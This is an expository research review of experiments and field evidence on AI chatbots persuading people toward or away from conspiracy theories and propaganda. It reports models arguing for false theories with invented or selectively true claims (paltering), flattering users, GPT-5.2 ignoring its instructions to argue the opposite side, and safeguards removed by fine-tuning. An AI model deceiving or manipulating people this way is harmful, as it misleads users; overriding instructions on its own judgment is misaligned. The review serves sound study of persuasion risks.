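If the model had always complied, a 64% effect would have meant a rise of about 7.6 points. By this rough calculation, weaker arguments explain about 4 of the 7 points that the constraint removed, and non-compliance explains the other 3. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to non-compliance, but on these figures weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

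The model probably refused most often when the theory was least plausible, so the theories it agreed to promote may have been the easier ones. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also left out debunking conversations about theories that GPT-4o would have declined to promote. Bunking was still weaker than debunking, by 3.1 points, though the interval ran from 0.1 to 6.1.

The researchers recruited people for each study separately, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. Comparing the two studies is therefore less reliable than comparing bunking with debunking within the third, where the researchers assigned people at random. A manipulator would never add a truth constraint to their own chatbot, so the constraint helps only if the developer builds it into the model.

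### Misleading people with true statements

The constrained model still raised belief by 4.6 points, mostly with accurate claims. Costello and colleagues think it did this by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

Suppose someone wants a village to believe that its bakery secretly sells supermarket bread. They could truthfully say that a supermarket van stops behind the bakery at five every morning, that the oven broke down in March, that the owner refused to show a reporter the kitchen, and that the staff have signed confidentiality agreements. They could leave out that the van delivers milk, that an engineer fixed the oven the same day, that the reporter turned up during the morning rush, and that the agreements protect a recipe for rye bread.

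A fact-checker who takes these claims one at a time will pass all four. But each is about as likely to be true of an honest bakery as of a dishonest one, so together they are almost no evidence of whether the bakery is honest. To notice this, the fact-checker has to ask what the claims are supposed to show and what the speaker left out. Costello and colleagues expect automated deception detectors to have the same difficulty. An opponent could supply the missing facts, as in Milgrom and Roberts's model, but there is no opponent in a private conversation with a manipulator's AI.

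Sticking to accurate claims may reduce a manipulator's persuasiveness even less than the third study suggests. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first study and 11.5 in the second, close to the averages for all bunking conversations. Those conversations may have been about theories with more suggestive facts to draw on. The truth constraint may also have made GPT-4o hedge or mention evidence against the theory, which could have weakened its case more than giving up false claims did.

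*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) also found that an AI model can still persuade people when it is told not to deceive them. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. In one version, it was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, it had the same hidden goal but was told not to invent information or deceive anyone.

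On public policy, 30.3% of replies from the first version, which had manipulative instructions, contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the second. Both versions were more persuasive than cards with one-sided information, with no significant difference between the two versions. On supplements, however, the first version reversed more people's preferences than the second. The rule may have made so little difference to persuasion on policy because neither side of a policy question is false, whereas a model that has to argue honestly for a false theory soon runs out of good arguments.

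Ordinary training may also encourage paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that models paltered more often, and more harmfully, after training that rewards answers people rate highly. OpenAI has tried to forbid it. The February 2025 version of its rules for its models prohibited steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting important perspectives, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. OpenAI has since revised those rules.

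### Four models with the same instructions

In the fourth study, Costello and colleagues compared the safeguards that companies had built into four leading models. They randomly assigned people to one of the models with its default safety settings. The instructions allowed every model to invent evidence, so any restraint had to come from the model itself. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the participant's conspiracy theory.

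| Model | Conversations in which it complied | Claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in 15.6% of conversations. In 62.5%, it ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. A manipulator's chatbot built on GPT-5.2 would therefore have argued against the theory more often than for it.

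The other three models argued persuasively for both sides. When told to argue against the theories, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. Claude's effect was somewhat larger when it argued for the theories, and Gemini's when it argued against them. All three changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had, perhaps partly because their conversations contained about twice as many words.

Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini but persuaded people at least as well. This fits earlier evidence that false claims are not more persuasive in themselves. It also means the share of false claims is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, since Claude still made many of them and complied with requests most often.

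One company's safeguards do little to stop a manipulator who can switch to a rival's model that complies. They do protect the people who use that company's products, but they could fail if the company itself wanted to mislead people. Costello and colleagues warn that most of these models would probably comply in that case and succeed in misleading people.

### Measuring willingness to persuade

Researchers can't ethically test on real people whether an AI can talk someone into violence. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) therefore measured whether a model would try, using a test called the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation. They argue that an attempt matters even if it fails in the test, because it might succeed with a more vulnerable person or when repeated on a large scale.

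The test uses three models. The first is told to persuade a user of a statement. The second plays the user, who thinks the statement is almost certainly false, and the two exchange messages for three rounds. The third judges whether each of the first model's messages tries to persuade. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions (cake is better than pie) through conspiracy theories to encouragement of serious crimes.

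The third model agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time. It could not reliably rate how persuasive a message was meant to be, so the results show only whether a model attempted to persuade.

Most of the models from 2024 and 2025 tried to persuade the user of nearly every conspiracy theory. They differed more on the most harmful statements. GPT-4o argued for 59 of 100 harmful acts but refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Its developers had apparently trained it to refuse to help with crimes, but not to refuse to argue for them.

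*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme statements after the researchers shared their results with Google. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, however, complied with almost every request, including the most harmful. When the model was set to reason for longer, its rate of attempts on the most harmful topics fell from about 90% to 25%.

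In the same update, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the most harmful statements. But they refused only 15% to 20% of the time when asked to argue for conspiracy theories or for statements about escaping human control. Their developers had mostly stopped them from arguing for violent crime, but not for the kind of false belief that the bunking experiments studied.

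GPT-5.2, the next version, complied 21% of the time in the fourth bunking study. That study and FAR.AI's test differ in their instructions and users, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Claude complied more often in the bunking study than in FAR.AI's test, so the differences between the tests probably don't explain most of the drop for OpenAI's models. If so, a single release changed OpenAI's model from helping both sides to mostly helping correctors, and a later release could reverse that.

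### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, and nobody seems to have repeated the bunking experiment with them and published the results. Developers' own tests cover related behavior. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports the results of giving two models 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations with someone running a covert influence campaign, the figures were 94% and 90%.

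Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run such a campaign by themselves. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, two new models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, completed more than half. Safeguards therefore prevent more harm as models become more capable, and a manipulator gains more by removing them.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that Opus 4.7 would refuse to argue for a conspiracy theory in a private conversation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested models in 13,590 scenarios, including sales, bargaining and debate, and found that no model had a stable tendency to manipulate. A model that behaved well in one setting could behave badly in another, so a good score on election requests may not carry over to requests about vaccines or the moon landing.

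### What models do when nobody tells them to persuade

Most people who talk with a chatbot are asking a general assistant a question, not talking with a chatbot run by a campaign. The assistant's default behavior determines which way it shifts their views.

For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and the monitoring company NewsGuard asked the six most used chatbots in the United States 30 questions about 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. Half of the questions were worded as if the story were true, such as one about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and challenged them more often than search engines did.

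Ordinary chatbots therefore act as correctors by default, though they fail fairly often. Manipulators can also influence a chatbot's answers without changing the model directly, by filling the web with false articles. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, who found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Correctors can publish articles too, and fact-checking articles can improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

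Policy questions have no answer key, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the opinion changes in deliberative polls as its standard. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives their opinions, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts, and then gives their opinions again. The study tested whether talking with an AI changes people's views in the same direction.

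In one study, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six models about proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered. Nobody told the models to persuade. A control group talked with a model about travel. On average, people who discussed the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as the citizens in the polls, both on American politics and on rules for chatbots. The control group showed no such pattern, and the six models had very similar effects.

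But the AI conversations hardly changed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which the deliberative polls had narrowed by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 10. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may be more likely than another citizen to tell users what they want to hear.

This is only indirect evidence about the balance between manipulators and correctors. About half of the proposals concerned chatbots themselves, and an AI is hardly a neutral adviser on that subject. Still, the evidence suggests that these models were not moving users' opinions in a direction that informed discussion would not.

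### Open models and removed safeguards

The main objection to relying on safeguards is that determined manipulators can avoid them by running their own copies of open-weight models. The developer can't monitor or recall these copies, and users can retrain them to remove their safeguards. Open-weight models are also persuasive enough to be useful to manipulators. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, the DeepSeek model misled people about as well as Claude did.

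Safeguards on closed models can fail too. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to weaken its safeguards, its refusal rate on the most harmful topics fell from 10–40% to 0–3%. Retraining an open model takes technical skill, which may deter some people but is unlikely to stop a government or a well-funded campaign. Costello and colleagues present their truth constraint as a proof of concept and accept that it would not stop a determined actor.

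The usual reply is that most people talk to a few large services. Someone who asks ChatGPT about chemtrails gets OpenAI's safeguards, even if a manipulator has altered another model. The manipulator still has to get people to talk to the altered model, and the advertisement that drew 73 people out of 8,000 suggests that this is difficult.

Suppose 1,000 people in the example town ask a large service about the rumor, and it lowers each person's belief by 5 points. A manipulator whose unrestricted model raises each person's belief by 12 points would need to reach about 417 people to cancel this out. The reply therefore works if altered models have small audiences, but not if manipulators can put them where people already are, for example behind fake accounts on social media.

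Companies that run their own models can also watch for abuse and close accounts, which forces some manipulators to switch to other, possibly less capable models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but it can cover only operations that Anthropic noticed. Companies also can't cut off someone who runs a model on their own computer.

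### Who decides what counts as true

A truth constraint depends on somebody's judgment of what is true. In the third bunking study, GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate, so that judgment came from its training, which is sometimes wrong about the facts. A model that refused to argue for any conspiracy theory would also refuse to argue for the few that are true.

Developers or governments could also bias that judgment. Jones and colleagues point out that the true answer in their experiments was also the one the model would have given if asked neutrally. Models may argue better for whatever answer they already lean toward. If so, a developer who trained a model to lean toward a falsehood could give that falsehood the advantage the truth had in these experiments.

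Something like this may already happen without the developer intending it. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to the Chinese government's control of the media, and found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

The concern is weaker for rules about evidence than for rules about conclusions. A developer can forbid a model to invent studies without deciding which theory of the Kennedy assassination is true. The third bunking study suggests that this kind of rule is quite effective, since GPT-4o became much worse at promoting false theories even though it had no list of forbidden ones. Under such a rule, a lawyer, novelist or debating student could still ask for the best honest case for an unpopular view, whereas GPT-5.2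 might argue for the other side instead.

Stopping paltering, which is misleading people with true facts, requires more judgment. To classify the milk delivery as a relevant omission, the model has to roughly estimate whether the bakery is honest. A stricter rule against paltering comes closer to being a rule about which conclusions are acceptable.

OpenAI handles part of this conflict by separating a small set of fixed rules, which no user or business can override, from a larger set of defaults that they can change. *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this as a way to give people as much freedom as safety allows. Whether honesty is a fixed rule or a default matters a great deal, because an operator who wants to manipulate people can turn off a default.

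Hewitt and colleagues propose judging a model's influence by comparing it with the effect of deliberation among citizens, which doesn't require first agreeing on the right answer. They acknowledge that someone must still choose the experts' briefing materials, that the approach comes from Western liberal democracy, and that polls go out of date. They warn developers against training models to match the polls, since a model may sometimes have better information than the citizens did.

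## Evidence from real use: cost, audience and campaigns

Outside a study, manipulators and correctors first have to get people to talk with an AI, and each side's reach depends largely on how well it can do this.

### The price of a conversation

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of changing people's minds through AI dialogue. They first ran two experiments with about 10,400 people, in which a conversation with Anthropic's Claude changed policy views about as much as a video did. In one, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower in-state college tuition rose by about 13 percentage points with either method, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later.

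The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms to try to get people to talk with the AI, first without payment and then with the one-dollar offer described earlier. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The table shows the cost of persuading one more person to support the policy, assuming the effect from the experiment carries over.

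| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, unpaid chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 for chatting | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid chat on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

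Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. In the unpaid campaign, the researchers spent $199.74 on advertisements and got 55 conversations, so attracting people made up almost 99% of the cost. Cheaper models therefore won't make persuasion much cheaper, but a model with twice the effect would halve the cost per person persuaded. The researchers had told Claude to build rapport, and it wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that it would have been more persuasive if it had provided more information.

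The comparison with advertising depends heavily on how much of a video's effect survives when viewers can ignore it, as they can at home but not in an experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this share. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because real campaigns often have minimal effects. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. At the median estimate, advertising would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than the chatbots. It would cost about the same as the cheapest chatbot method if only 2% of the effect survived.

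Some difference in treatment is reasonable, since a person typing replies must be paying some attention. But people who came from Meta's platforms seemed less willing to engage than those on Prolific, so the chatbot's effect would probably shrink too. The claim that chatbots are cheaper is therefore weak.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that advertising is easier to scale than conversation. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and conversations with all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to half of all American adults would persuade about 57,000. A month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them if 1% of the effect remained, or about 290,000 if 14% did.

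None of these costs depends on whether the message is true, but correctors may get better value from arguing against conspiracy theories than from arguing about policy. In *Just the Facts*, arguing with the AI moved about 21 percentage points more believers into the "false" half of the scale than the control conversation did. At $3.68 per conversation, that would be about $17 for each additional believer moved, measured immediately afterward. This assumes that believers are as willing as anyone else to click on the advertisement, which they probably aren't.

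### Who chooses to talk

Even people who sign up for a study may resist a correcting AI. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on transcripts from the 2024 debunking study. Resistance was prominent among the participants most invested in their theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as gullible, and one said it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows" when the world was much darker. People like this seem unlikely to seek out a debunking chatbot outside a study. Some parents dropped out of the HPV vaccine trial, which suggests that people who are less committed may not keep using one either.

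DebunkBot, the chatbot from the 2024 study, is open to the public, but user numbers don't seem to be available. Its users could be believers or people looking for arguments to use on a relative.

The bunking AI's higher ratings are some indirect evidence that people prefer an AI that agrees with them. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite an experiment in four countries in which people were more willing to engage with a fact-check that confirmed a claim than with one that refuted it. Neither result shows whether people would choose a chatbot that agreed with them over one that didn't.

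People's politics also seem to affect which AI they ask. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests sent on the social network X between February and September 2025 to Grok, X's own chatbot, or Perplexity, an AI search tool. Users who asked Grok leaned Republican, and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. In an experiment, Republicans and Democrats also reacted differently to fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but not when they knew Perplexity had. A corrector could therefore lose part of the audience because of the chatbot's name, regardless of what the fact-check contains.

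### Hiding the purpose of a conversation

A manipulator can disguise a persuasive chatbot as something else. A health agency usually has to say who it is and what it wants, and would lose trust if people found out it had hidden this.

Correctors seem to lose little persuasive power by being honest once a conversation has started. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or said it was an AI. In *Just the Facts*, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference either. Honesty is a handicap earlier, when people decide whether to start the conversation, because few want a machine to argue with them, while many might respond to an offer of something they already want.

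OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one example, a dating scam very likely run from Cambodia. The scammers bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram, a messaging app. There, human scammers and automated chatbots drew them into paying for a series of "missions". Messages that the scammers pasted into ChatGPT suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this.

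No experiment seems to have compared how many people respond to honest and disguised advertisements for the same chatbot, so the size of the handicap is unknown. Disguise can also limit a chatbot's chances to persuade. Kalla's covert chatbot barely changed people's views because it had to wait for the subject to come up. The dating scam avoided this problem because the men had come to talk about the subject of the chatbot's lies. It would be harder for a chatbot posing as a recipe assistant to bring up the moon landing.

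### Political campaigns that used AI

The political campaigns that OpenAI has exposed mostly used AI for writing, not for conversations with the public. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), an article for The Record, describes two campaigns whose accounts OpenAI had banned by October 2026.

The Russian campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a fake research center and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. They used ChatGPT to write forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

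The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI found that false stories placed in established media reached more people than posts from fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one case, Russian operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Polish news site reported on one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting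 an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work.

The campaigns show that AI does not solve the problem of finding an audience. In its February report, OpenAI described a single batch of AI-written posts, some of which got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them probably explained most of the difference. According to LAist, Ben Nimmo of OpenAI had said in 2024 that AI did not help such campaigns with distribution, their main challenge. Manipulators have responded by borrowing or inventing institutions. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that accounts in Russia had used ChatGPT to promote a self-described "expert community" called the International Burke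 Institute.

None of this evidence measures whether people believed the claims. An official denial shows that a claim reached an official, but the public may have ignored the claim or heard of it only through the denial. The Polish politician could have believed the story about the school or simply found it useful.

These are also only the campaigns that OpenAI caught. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that the Russian operators were caught partly because they used AI as a shortcut, so more careful operators may be missing from the record. The February report describes a much larger Chinese effort, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that ran AI models on its own computers. OpenAI learned about it because one person used ChatGPT to edit status reports. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the operators apparently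 went ahead without it.

Known campaigns can also look more effective than they were, because much of the evidence comes from the operators' own reports. The Russian operators, for example, took credit for events they had not caused. The record therefore shows little about how many people manipulators reach, and almost nothing about how many they persuade through dialogue.

### How well ordinary chatbots correct false stories

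Correctors have an advantage that these campaigns lacked, because many people already bring their questions to general chatbots. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, those chatbots usually debunked foreign propaganda.

NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it began by correcting the story, assessed the evidence accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

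The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed on most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Overall, the summaries left false stories unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. This matters for reach because people see the summaries without deciding to consult an AI. The better summaries also appeared more often. Google showed one for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing for fewer than half.

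Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and said it had already updated some answers. Microsoft's search engine stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared. Repeating the test would therefore probably give better results, even if the systems were no better at handling new stories.

The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports less favorable results from a study that put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, as did almost 52% of Grok's. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because NPR checked whether an answer got the main point right, and an answer can do that while getting a date wrong.

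NPR also tested only in English. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that leading AI tools repeated false pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. A second NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. The gap arose mainly because Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Refusing does less harm than repeating the claim, but it does not correct a false belief.

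Western chatbots also used to refuse more often. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate at which chatbots spread false information had doubled in a year, by NewsGuard's measure. During that time, developers had given chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Both changes made chatbots more useful as correctors but also gave them more chances to repeat false claims.

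### Checking claims on X

X is the best place to observe AI correction in use, because people there publicly ask Grok about posts. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, the chatbot's first months on the platform. About 18% were requests to verify something. Most users tried Grok only once, and 1.5% used it five or more times.

Grok's replies reach few people. The median reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so it mostly informed the person who had asked. People who see a false post usually won't see Grok's answer unless they open the conversation below it.

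On Community Notes, X's other correction system, volunteers write notes about misleading posts. X shows a note to everyone who sees the post if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A note therefore reaches far more people than a chatbot's reply, but few posts get one. Wack and Warren's main sample has 29,294 posts that users asked Grok to check in early 2026. Only 3.3% of them had a displayed note, about one for every thirty answers Grok gave.

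In 2025, X began testing notes written by AI, with people still rating them. This could increase the number of notes, but it wouldn't make raters more likely to agree on them. In the data from Bobek and colleagues, only 5% of the posts that people asked Grok about had received any note, and raters found 19% of the notes helpful enough to display. There seems to be no good evidence yet on whether notes written by AI change more people's beliefs.

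People also need help recognizing true claims. Grok judged 51% of the questioned posts to be true, counting only those on which it gave a clear verdict. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity check a sample of these verdicts, it agreed with at least 80% of them. A manipulator can gain by making people doubt accurate reports. A chatbot can tell people that a post is true, but Community Notes offers no defense against this tactic because X does not display notes saying that a post is accurate. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes about the questioned posts anyway.

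It is harder to tell whether people believe the chatbot, because nobody asked these users what they thought before and after Grok's reply. Someone who asks "is this true?" under a political opponent's post may already be sure that it's false and want Grok to embarrass the opponent. Wack and Warren used an AI model to classify the requests, and it labeled 24% of them as rhetorical or not really questions. In a separate experiment, Renault and colleagues found that reading AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Grok's replies plausibly help too, but participants in the experiment did not choose which claims to check or which chatbot to ask.

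### Who pays and who acts first

Deception can pay for itself. If a scammer pays $3.68 per conversation and takes $500 from one person in every hundred, a hundred conversations cost $368 and leave a profit of $132, which the scammer can spend on more advertisements. Political manipulators don't need a profit if a government pays them, and some sell their services. OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of an operator for hire.

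Talking strangers out of a conspiracy theory earns little money. Governments, charities and research funders usually pay for correction, and volunteers write Community Notes without pay. A corrector that has to buy its audience will therefore often have less to spend than a manipulator. Judging by the Russian operators' exaggerated reports to their superiors, manipulators waste some of their money, but a government may be able to afford that.

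AI companies are an important exception because they correct false beliefs as a by-product of a service people already want. They don't have to pay several dollars to attract each person who asks about a rumor. If answering costs about as much as running the model did for Chen and colleagues, each correction costs around 5 cents. This is probably correctors' largest practical advantage, but it depends on the companies continuing to value accuracy. They also want people to keep using their products, which gives them a reason to avoid telling users they are wrong.

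Manipulators usually act first, because a corrector can't answer a claim before someone makes it. In the data from Bobek and colleagues, Grok typically replied within three minutes of a request, but the typical request to verify a post came six hours after the post appeared. Helpful Community Notes typically took 21 hours. AI can now write a correction in almost no time, but someone still has to ask for it.

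A fast answer can also be wrong, especially when reliable information is scarce. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok made mistakes in the first days of that war, when an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views. Delay matters most when people act on a rumor straight away, because a later correction can't undo the damage. In 2020, the rumor that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks in Europe and North America (Uko, *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, 2026).

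Correctors can sometimes warn people before a rumor spreads, if they can predict it. Linegar and colleagues warned voters about claims of non-citizens voting, which were predictable because similar claims circulate at every American election. They could not have prepared anyone for the story that Ukraine had bombed a particular monastery.
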